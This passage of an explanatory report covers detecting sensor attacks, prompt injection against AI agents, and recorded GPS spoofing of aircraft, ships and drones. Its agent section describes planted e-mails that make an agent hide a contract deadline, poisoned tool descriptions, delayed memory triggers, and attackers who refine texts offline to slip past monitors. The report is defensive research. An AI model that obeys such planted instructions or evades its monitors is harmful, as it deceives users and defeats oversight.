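Chebolu and colleagues tested the ranking on a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Their detector caught 82.8% of random changes to single channels, with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%. They also examined cases that each paired a decision with one to four channels. In 64.7% of these cases, some small change would affect the decision without registering in the detector, at least to a first approximation. In a separate comparison of matched attacks, the detector caught 95.9% of random changes (the median over five splits of the data) but 49.2% of changes designed to account for both the detector and the decision.

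Attacks kept between 37% and 100% of their effect when the adversary designed them using substitute models of the same type rather than the detector itself. Some of these substitutes were trained on only a tenth of the data.

An auditor with time for only ten checks found a median of four real vulnerabilities by following the ranking. Checking in random order found none, and starting with the cases closest to triggering an alarm found two. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly the sources affect the decision and not on the detector, also found four. After 100 checks, the ranking had little advantage over random order, with 15 vulnerabilities found against 13.

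Another test applied the method to crop data from five sources, where six of the 31 possible combinations allowed a harmful change that the detector could not detect. Checking fertiliser use directly left two of these combinations, while checking acreage directly left none. A drone has different sensors, so its designer would have to repeat the calculation rather than copy the order from either example. The formula also treats all sources in a combination as equally easy to reach, but in practice one transmitter by the road can falsify two satellite receivers more easily than an intruder can falsify one barometer.

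### Attack or fault

An alarm from any of these detectors indicates that the data are inconsistent, but usually not why. The early-warning method of Ganiuly and colleagues does not identify the cause. Doing so would be difficult for one of their two attacks, in which they delayed the control software by small, irregular amounts to imitate competition for computing time. Either malicious software or an overloaded processor could cause such delays, and the drone would move the same way in both cases.

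Satellite signals provide more evidence for distinguishing an attack from a fault. If the distance to one satellite is wrong and the others agree, the cause is probably a reflection or a fault in that satellite. If all the distances shift together to give one consistent false position, an accidental cause is much less plausible. Repeated failures of authentication tags under good reception suggest forgery.

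Even when a pattern is much more typical of attacks than of faults, most alarms based on it can come from faults, because faults are common. Suppose 90% of attacks and only 1% of faults produce the pattern, but faults are 1,000 times as frequent as attacks. The pattern then appears in about 0.9 attacks for every ten faults, so an alarm is still about eleven times as likely to come from a fault. The ratio of faults to attacks would be much lower over a war zone than over a quiet suburb.

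Comparing drones can help identify the cause of an error more than studying one can. If several drones of different makes report false positions over the same district and recover when they leave it, the cause is probably a transmitter in the area. If the errors follow a software version from one city to another, the cause is probably a bug. Two failures close together are not enough to infer a transmitter, since two Amazon drones at Pendleton crashed four minutes apart after the same update. To make the comparison, the operator needs the raw signals and sensor readings from before the alarm, because the drone's position estimate may already contain the false data.

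## Experiments on software agents that read hostile text

A drone can check its sensor readings against the laws of physics, but a software agent cannot check an e-mail that way. Researchers have measured how often planted text changes what an agent does, and have tried several ways of detecting such changes in time.

### One stream of text

A language model receives a long series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and the e-mails that a tool has fetched all arrive in the same series. If $u$ is the request, $d$ the fetched text and $\Vert$ joins one to the other, the agent's next action is

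$$a = \pi(u \,\Vert\, d)$$

The model receives $u$ and $d$ as one string, and no separate signal marks where $u$ ends and $d$ begins. Developers can mark the boundary with labels and train the model to give less weight to text after the label. This helps, but the labels are tokens like any others, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Someone could type a command in the database language SQL into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never runs the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. Inside a language model, he writes, there is only ever the "next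 token", so there are no separate channels for commands and content.

### An inbox with one planted e-mail

In one scenario from the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check the inbox for anything urgent. One e-mail looks like advertising but contains instructions to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline.

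There are several chances to notice this:

- When the mail tool returns the messages, a classifier can search them for text that addresses an agent and not a human reader.
- While the model processes the advertisement, its internal activity may change in a way that another program recognises.
- When the agent asks to mark a message as read, a check can compare that action with the request, which was only for a summary.
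- The log shows that the agent read an advertisement and then altered an unrelated message.
- The user could compare the summary with the inbox, but then there was little point in asking for a summary.

Dziemian and colleagues think people will rarely notice that an agent has been tricked, because users tend to see only the final answer and the logs are too long and complex to inspect. Automatic checks have to distinguish attacks from honest e-mails, which also contain instructions. For example, a colleague may write "please disregard my earlier message", and a good assistant should take that into account.

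### False tool descriptions and false memories

An agent learns what its tools do from short descriptions, which are usually in the prompt with the user's request. Anyone who publishes a tool can put instructions in its description, which is called tool poisoning. The planted text is then in the prompt during every task, even if the agent never uses the tool. A classifier that examines only e-mails and web pages would miss it.

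The security company Ox Security searched 542,207 open-source software components for poisoned tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Many agents connect to tools through programs called MCP servers. Of the servers the company flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they don't measure how common poisoned tools are. Ox Security also has a commercial interest in the subject.

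Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. If an agent saves a planted sentence from an e-mail as a note, the sentence returns weeks later as part of the agent's own records, even if the user has deleted the e-mail. A check when the agent reads the e-mail would find no harmful action, and a check when it acts might no longer find the e-mail, so the agent's software would have to record where each note came from. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes but does not test a simpler version without stored notes, in which the planted text tells the agent to wait until the user assigns a task that needs the right tools.

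### From AgentDojo to public competitions

AgentDojo is a simulated office, chat service, travel agency and bank, with 97 user tasks. Pairing these with adversaries' goals gives 629 test cases. An attack succeeds if the adversary's goal is achieved in the simulation, for instance if the money has left the account. A program checks this, because a language model judge might be tricked by the same planted text.

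The standard test allows one attempt per case. In 2024 the best general-purpose message worked on GPT-4o, then a leading model, in 47.7% of cases. The message addressed the user and the model by name, and a wrong guess at either name cut the rate to about 23%. In the chat service, where the adversary controlled much of what the agent read, the rate was 92%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models also failed at the adversary's task. These figures are now out of date, but many later studies still use the test cases.

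Researchers can learn little from fixed messages about what a determined person could do, so the security company Gray Swan began running public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest competition up to then. Over four weeks, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its stated rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

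In many of these attempts, the participant was the agent's user and tried to talk it into breaking the rule. These direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks through material that the agent read. The comparison is rough because participants chose where to spend their effort, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. The organisers also replayed the best attacks against 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries, which is less surprising because the organisers had picked attacks that had already worked.

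Dziemian and colleagues' competition was smaller (464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios) and stricter. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants could try as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real adversary seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what can happen in a single turn. That bound may be too low, because the number of successes rose linearly with the number of attempts until the end, so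 participants were still finding attacks that worked.

### Rates for 2026 models

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, very strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so the attempts are evidently not independent. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Repeated attempts therefore help an adversary less than the formula predicts, though making a hundred attempts instead of one still raised the success rate about thirteenfold.

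Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026 in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for its model Claude Opus 5. It used 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an adversary allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

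In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on. It used a different set of 1,810 attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% on this set and 20.0% on the other, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against Astra, down from 3.77%. OpenAI also uses this kind of attacker to train the model, so I expect outside attackers to do better.

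The channel that delivers the text can matter as much as the model. In *LivePI*, a benchmark from May 2026, planted e-mails succeeded in 2 to 20% of cases depending on the model, while planted messages in a group chat succeeded against every model tested. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards).

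Newer models are not always harder to trick. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, GPT-5 was tricked in 26.3% of attacked runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. The average across all models was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when fixed rules judged the same runs. That gap of about four points is larger than some of the improvements that developers report.

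### Classifiers on incoming text

Software can catch planted text before the agent reads it. Debenedetti and colleagues added a classifier that examined every tool result and stopped the agent if it found an injection. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

Even a low false-alarm rate can disrupt many tasks, because one task can involve many documents. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and the agent has to read 20 of them, at least one false alarm occurs in 18% of tasks. The harm depends on how the system responds to an alarm. PromptGuard, a widely used detector, discards the whole e-mail or document, so the agent loses the information it needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that under one attack, a small model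 behind PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' real tasks, which would be enough for an adversary who only wants to stop the work.

Classifiers also miss attacks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that an adversary can hide an instruction in a puzzle that a small classifier cannot solve but the agent's larger model can. A classifier as capable as the agent would close that gap, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

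### Readings of the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. In the simplest version it calculates

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers and $w$ and $b$ come from training on examples with and without planted instructions. The probe raises an alarm when $s$ is too high. The hope is that rewording an instruction changes its surface but not the way the model represents it internally. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this method, which excludes most companies that rent a model over the internet, and a probe trained on one model generally won't fit another.

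Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes on many of its products. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, though this could also describe a classifier that reads plain text. Some products add "auto mode", in which a second classifier blocks dangerous actions. The table shows Anthropic's results for models with extended thinking. The adversary had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten per scenario in browser use.

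| Setting and model | Safeguard | Successful attempts, without → with | Scenarios broken, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | probes | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
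| Browser, Opus 4.8 | auto mode | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | auto mode | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | auto mode | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attempts by roughly 70% on both Opus models but by less than 10% on Mythos 5. In computer use, they cut them by less than a third on Opus 4.8. The last column matters more against a persistent adversary, and there the probes sometimes made no difference.

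Auto mode did much better, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, though the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The comparison also covers only attacks, so it does not measure how many legitimate actions auto mode would block.

Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions, but this difference does not guarantee independence. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if they tended to miss the same attacks. For example, a planted instruction that closely resembles the user's own task might well pass both.

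### Checks of each action against the request

A check on actions tests whether the agent's next step serves what the user wanted, regardless of how an instruction is worded. In the inbox example, marking the contract message as read does not serve a request for a summary. *StepGuard* (2026) places a separate guard model in front of every tool call and scores the guard on both the attacks it stops and the tasks the agent still completes.

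PIPETTE, a system from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, trains the agent to make this check itself. According to Help Net Security, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases that the researchers had chosen as weak spots. The agent finished 63 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before training, so the training did no visible harm, and the apparent gain could be chance.

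These checks work best when the harmful action is out of place. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, such as inserting a backdoor when the user had asked for a bug fix, which requires editing the same code. Checks can also make the opposite error and block honest third-party instructions. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* uses, includes helpful instructions in the material an agent reads, so a guard that blocks everything the user didn't explicitly request would fail on it.

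### Monitoring the whole sequence

Some attacks only become visible over several steps. Reading a customer file and sending an e-mail are both normal, but e-mailing a stranger right after reading the file may not be. OpenAI uses a monitor to track all of Astra's tool use, which OpenAI says takes a significant amount of computing. The monitor is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, but a planted instruction can lead to the same actions, such as sending out private data.

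David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs along with every tool call, and paying attention to calls that fail. An adversary usually has to refine an attack, and the failures of early versions can reveal it. The benchmark figures for 15 or 200 attempts don't account for this chance of detection, because nobody intervenes after the first failure. If a monitor had a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, an adversary would have only a 3.5% chance of making 15 attempts unnoticed. However, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an adversary could refine a text on their own copy of an agent and send only the finished version.

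Dziemian and colleagues, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), note that adaptive attackers have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rates were zero.

### Designs that stop text from steering actions

A designer can also try to make detection unnecessary by arranging the system so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions the agent takes. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent, before reading anything, selects the tools it needs for the task and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise e-mails, for example, keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them. The restriction lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%.

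The method fails when the task itself needs the tools that the adversary wants, as it did in 17% of the test cases. It also fails when nobody can list the tools in advance because the result of one step determines the next. Under attack, agents with any of the tested defences, including this one, completed 15 to 20% fewer tasks.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the agent's work between two models and conventional software. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as a date or a name. The software carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse to send private data to an address taken from a stranger's e-mail. Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through the agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic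 Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES's protection as deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules rather than relying on a model's judgement.

In the inbox example, the plan would be to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. An advertisement could not make the agent mark a message as read, because the plan does not include that step. The planted text could still make the content false without causing any unauthorised action. For example, it could lead the second model to leave the deadline out of the summary. Debenedetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hotel's listing leads the agent to recommend that hotel every time.

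This protection prevents the agent from doing some tasks. For example, it cannot carry out the reasonable request "Do whatever Anna asks in her last e-mail", because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read. David C likes a related rule, under which a model that processes somebody's text has only that person's privileges. The Record noted that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

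### Whether the problem can be solved

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that outsiders can trick them into using their authority on the outsiders' behalf. He says the models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that training and labels only add one on top. He therefore wants organisations to limit what a tricked agent could do, and to avoid using language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

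The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The article treats the result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a possible turning point. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together bring the success rate down to "~0", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. Anthropic is more careful in its system card, where it warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, but adds that real adversaries get fewer attempts than its testers.

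Others doubt that the low rates will hold outside the developers' tests. PYMNTS described an earlier success rate of 1% as still a meaningful risk. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so its claim needs independent confirmation, but *INFUSE* also found rates far above zero.

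Much of the disagreement comes from treating guarantees and measured success rates as the same question. David C's argument concerns guarantees, so no attack success rate measured in a finite test can refute it. The argument doesn't imply that rates must stay high, and the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows that they can fall quickly. Whether a low rate is good enough depends on how many agents read the text. Anthropic notes that a single planted instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that visits it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.2% comply, the adversary has tricked 200.

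When a user can fix a task's steps in advance, a design like CaMeL can rule out particular harmful actions whatever the model reads. Agents that must decide their next step from someone else's text still depend on training and detectors, which developers continue to pay outsiders to try to break. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, announces a three-week public contest, co-sponsored by several laboratories, with large prizes for attacks on agents as customers use them.

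## Field records of false satellite navigation signals

The trials at White Sands and off the Italian coast each had one target, whose operators had agreed to the test. Elsewhere, military transmitters now send false signals over whole regions, and traces of these signals appear in the position broadcasts of thousands of aircraft and ships.

### How interference appears in the data

Airliners broadcast their position about twice a second through a system called ADS-B, along with a code for its accuracy. Anyone with a cheap receiver can collect these messages. When someone jams an aircraft's GPS receiver, the accuracy code drops or the position disappears from the messages. A GPS receiver fooled by false signals may keep reporting high accuracy while the broadcast position jumps to an airport in another country, often along with the positions of other aircraft nearby. Analysts can still work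 out where the aircraft really is by comparing the times at which several ground stations receive its messages. There are few such stations at sea, and many military aircraft and small drones broadcast nothing.

Ships use a similar system, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval office in Bahrain that advises merchant ships, checks AIS data for impossible movements. Its advisory of 15 March flagged commercial ships of more than 1,000 gross tons whose positions implied a speed above 30 knots, which few cargo ships can reach (JMIC, 2026). This test finds only crude spoofing. If an adversary added a false drift of almost 15 knots to a ship sailing at 15 knots, the ship's reported position would be nearly 28 kilometres out after an hour, but the test would not flag it. JMIC also warns that AIS figures leave out ships that have switched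 the system off. Some crews falsify their own broadcasts to hide where they are, which can look like spoofing even though nobody has deceived the ship's receiver.

Many reports use "jamming" for both jamming and spoofing. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) described about 120 ships that appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, moving at nearly 50 knots without getting anywhere, and attributed this to jamming. Receivers with no usable signal would be unlikely to place 120 ships in the same circle, so false signals are the likelier cause. *Middle East on the Precipice*, by Windward, which sells ship-tracking analysis, also counts ships as jammed when they appear in the Omani desert. Most published counts for shipping therefore mix jamming and spoofing.

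Crews also report interference, and IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025), a summary by the airlines' trade association, lists 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from an association of flight operators, gives 41,000 spoofed flights for a single month in the summer of 2024. Most spoofed flights therefore probably never reached IATA's collection, to which not every airline contributes. IATA also searches data recorded on board for lost GPS signals and ground-proximity warnings, but a spoofed flight may have neither.

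### Spoofed flights since 2023

Spoofing began to severely affect civil aviation in September 2023, according to OPSGROUP. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites an estimate by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. The figure probably comes from OPSGROUP's counts of affected flights, which rose from 300 a day in January to around 1,500 in August. That is five times as many, or a 400% increase, but the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which OPSGROUP set up, had already called it a 500% increase.

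IATA also says that spoofing reports per 1,000 flights rose by 500%. The number of reports rose by only 375%, so IATA's data must have covered about a fifth fewer flights in the later period.

The baseline for the increase is also uncertain. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* put the average for January to March 2024 at 200 affected flights a day. GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety alarming pilots and aviation officials* reported a few dozen a day in February and more than 1,100 in August. Both used data from SkAI Data Services and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. Spoofing clearly increased a lot, but the percentage increase depends on the month and the version of the data. The daily number then fell to about 500 by late 2024.

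In April 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reported that GPS interference affected about 900 flights a day, a figure from SkAI's founder, Benoit Figuet. It covers all GPS interference, not only spoofing, so it can't be compared directly with the 1,500 spoofed flights of 2024.

Trends in interference differ between countries. *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (bb.lv, 2026) reports that Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, then 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (Mondo, 2026), citing CNN, gives 1,704 Finnish cases for 2025 and 421 for January and February 2026, an increase of almost half in the monthly rate. Interference can also occur far from any front. Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected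 GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that it affected dozens of aircraft over and around the country on 9 November 2026.

Pilots often notice spoofing because the map on the screen shifts by miles or the clock is wrong. They may also hear a warning to pull up while the aircraft is at a safe height, because the warning system compares a false position with its terrain map. Hunt reports that crews sometimes switch these warnings off. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that pilots will stop trusting the warnings.

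The GPS Spoofing Workgroup warned that a receiver can still hold false data after the false signal ends, even if it appears normal to the crew. Mondo reports that experts recommend resetting all systems after every affected flight.

### Ships around the Strait of Hormuz

Interference in the Gulf increased sharply after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 1,735 incidents on 655 cargo ships in the first three days. Most incidents lasted three to four hours. Later counts differ widely. For 7 March, Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* reported 559 incidents, while Windward reported more than 1,650 affected ships. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from another tracking company, found suspicious positions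 on only one ship in fifteen.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's List | 28 February to 2 March | cargo ships affected | 655 |
| Lloyd's List | 7 March | incidents | 559 |
| Windward | 7 March | ships affected | more than 1,650 |
| Pole Star Global | from 5 March | ships with suspicious positions, out of 3,396 | 231 |
| JMIC | 28 February to 13 March | larger ships apparently above 30 knots | several hundred |
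| Windward | January to March | events worldwide, 98% of them in the Gulf | about 978,000 |

The companies evidently define an affected ship differently, and their definitions of an event differ even more. Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents in roughly the first week of the war, so Windward's 978,000 events must be much smaller units. Any claim about a trend needs figures from a single source that has not changed its method.

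Sources can also give the wrong date for a figure. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the strait in June 2026. Windward had published the same number for four days in mid-June 2025. The year in the testimony is probably wrong, since far fewer ships were using the strait by June 2026.

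By August, reports of interference had fallen below their March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British navy office that collects reports from merchant ships. The overview also puts traffic visible on AIS about 90% below its prewar level, so the fall may partly reflect fewer ships. On 24 September, JMIC (2026) still described recurring interference in the Gulf.

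The ships' false positions do not show who sent the signals, and accounts differ. The National names Iran as the main instigator. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List early in the war that the most likely source was neighbouring countries defending themselves against Iranian strikes. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* also thought the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be involved. Many of the ships were probably affected unintentionally by attempts to stop drones and missiles.

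A ship's false position can also mislead nearby ships whose own receivers are working, because AIS broadcasts whatever position the receiver calculates and other ships plot it on their charts. Todd Humphreys, whose team carried out the drone and yacht trials, called the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display" in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An experienced crew may steer one ship through by eye, but this is much harder when a hundred other ships are broadcasting false positions.

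### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland

In March 2026, some of the long-range drones Ukraine was using to attack Russian oil ports on the Baltic came down in NATO countries. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three cases within about 48 hours. One drone crashed in Lithuania after crossing Belarus, one exploded in south-eastern Latvia, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. More crashed in Finland a few days later.

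In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and the political crisis that followed ended with the prime minister's resignation, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. The incursions continued into the autumn. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that by December Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 entries on 12 days, and that six drones had fallen on Estonian territory.

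The most detailed account of how Russia might cause this comes from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, as summarised by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. In this account, a strong noise signal first cuts the drone's receiver off from the satellites, and the receiver searches for another signal to lock onto. Russia then transmits a false signal, stronger than any other, which makes the drone calculate a position much deeper inside Russia than its real one. The drone turns west to correct the error and flies into NATO airspace. This method is cruder than the aligned takeover at White Sands, but it doesn't require the adversary to know where the drone is.

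One detail of the account is doubtful. It places the jamming transmitter in Kaliningrad, roughly 700 kilometres from Ust-Luga. Satellite navigation frequencies travel more or less in straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits a ground transmitter's range to about

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $d$ is in kilometres and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the transmitter and the receiver in metres. A transmitter on a 100-metre mast could reach an airliner at 11,000 metres from about 470 kilometres away, but a drone at 500 metres only from about 130. Drones near Ust-Luga were more likely in range of transmitters close by. According to Forsal.pl's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, Finnish authorities had reported Russian electronic warfare bases around the Gulf of Finland, including near St Petersburg, as well as in Kaliningrad.

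Officials have been more certain of interference than of its purpose. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said the drone shot down in May was "most likely" a Ukrainian one that had gone off course after jamming, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). A Latvian military official said the March drone had either strayed or encountered electronic warfare. Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesperson made the strongest claim, telling the Kyiv Independent that Moscow was redirecting the drones "on purpose".

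The case that Russia redirects drones deliberately rests mostly on motive. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, suggested that Russia may have discovered how much disorder a few stray drones can cause at little expense, according to UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, citing The Times. Russia could also test NATO's reactions this way. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly has evidence of intent but has not let outsiders check it.

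The westward turn is not strong evidence that a Russian crew meant to send the drones towards Estonia. Suppose a transmitter gives every drone in range the same false position $p'$. A drone whose target is at $g$ then flies in the direction $g - p'$, wherever it really is. If a crew protecting Ust-Luga chose St Petersburg's airport as the false position because many commercial drones are programmed not to fly near airports, every drone aimed at the port would turn west towards Estonia, even if the crew had not considered Estonia.

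Faragher's observations also fit a defensive purpose. He told The Telegraph that he could watch live spoofing along the Estonian border, and that the signals carried times that were wrong by years or decades. A drone's computer may crash when it receives such a date. False dates can therefore protect a port, but they are a poor way to steer a drone into another country.

Some drones may have strayed without any false signal. Military Times notes that targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, so small errors could add up. A drone that lost satellite navigation at the start of such a flight and flew three degrees off its heading would end up 50 kilometres to one side. Herem also listed human or technical mistakes in setting the routes among the possible causes.

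Finnish forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week of late March, according to Forsal.pl. At least seven came down in Finland and the three Baltic states between 23 and 31 March, equal to about 0.3% of that week's total. If Russia could redirect captured drones at will and wanted to, more would probably have come down in those countries. However, it might choose to redirect them only occasionally, and many diverted drones may have crashed or been shot down in Russia.

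The public evidence fits a side effect of general interference at least as well as it fits deliberate redirection. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes one drone that headed for the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September and turned back before the border. It might have flown out of the false signal, received a different one or followed its programmed route. Raw satellite data from a recovered flight computer could settle such a case. False positions that changed in response to individual drones' movements would be much stronger evidence of steering than a fixed false position.

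### The American drone lost over Iran in 2011

In December 2011, Iranian state television showed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iranian media had first said that the army shot it down. Officials then said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it and landed it. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the unit had jammed the drone's command link, forcing it onto autopilot, and had then given it false GPS positions. He claimed that the drone landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan, and that its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

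The NATO command in Afghanistan said the drone might be one that its operators had lost control of over the west of the country. Anonymous American officials blamed a malfunction and said there was no sign of hostile action. The landing could therefore have been a takeover (as the first official claim implied), manipulation (as the engineer claimed), or an accident.

The engineer's account is possible, but the attack would have been difficult to carry out. A military drone would normally use encrypted GPS signals, so the adversary would have had to block them and rely on the receiver falling back to civil ones, or rebroadcast them with altered delays. Landing an unfamiliar aircraft on a chosen strip would also have been much harder than steering the hovering drone at White Sands. However, the drone's good condition suggests a fairly controlled descent, which a loss of power alone would not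 easily explain.

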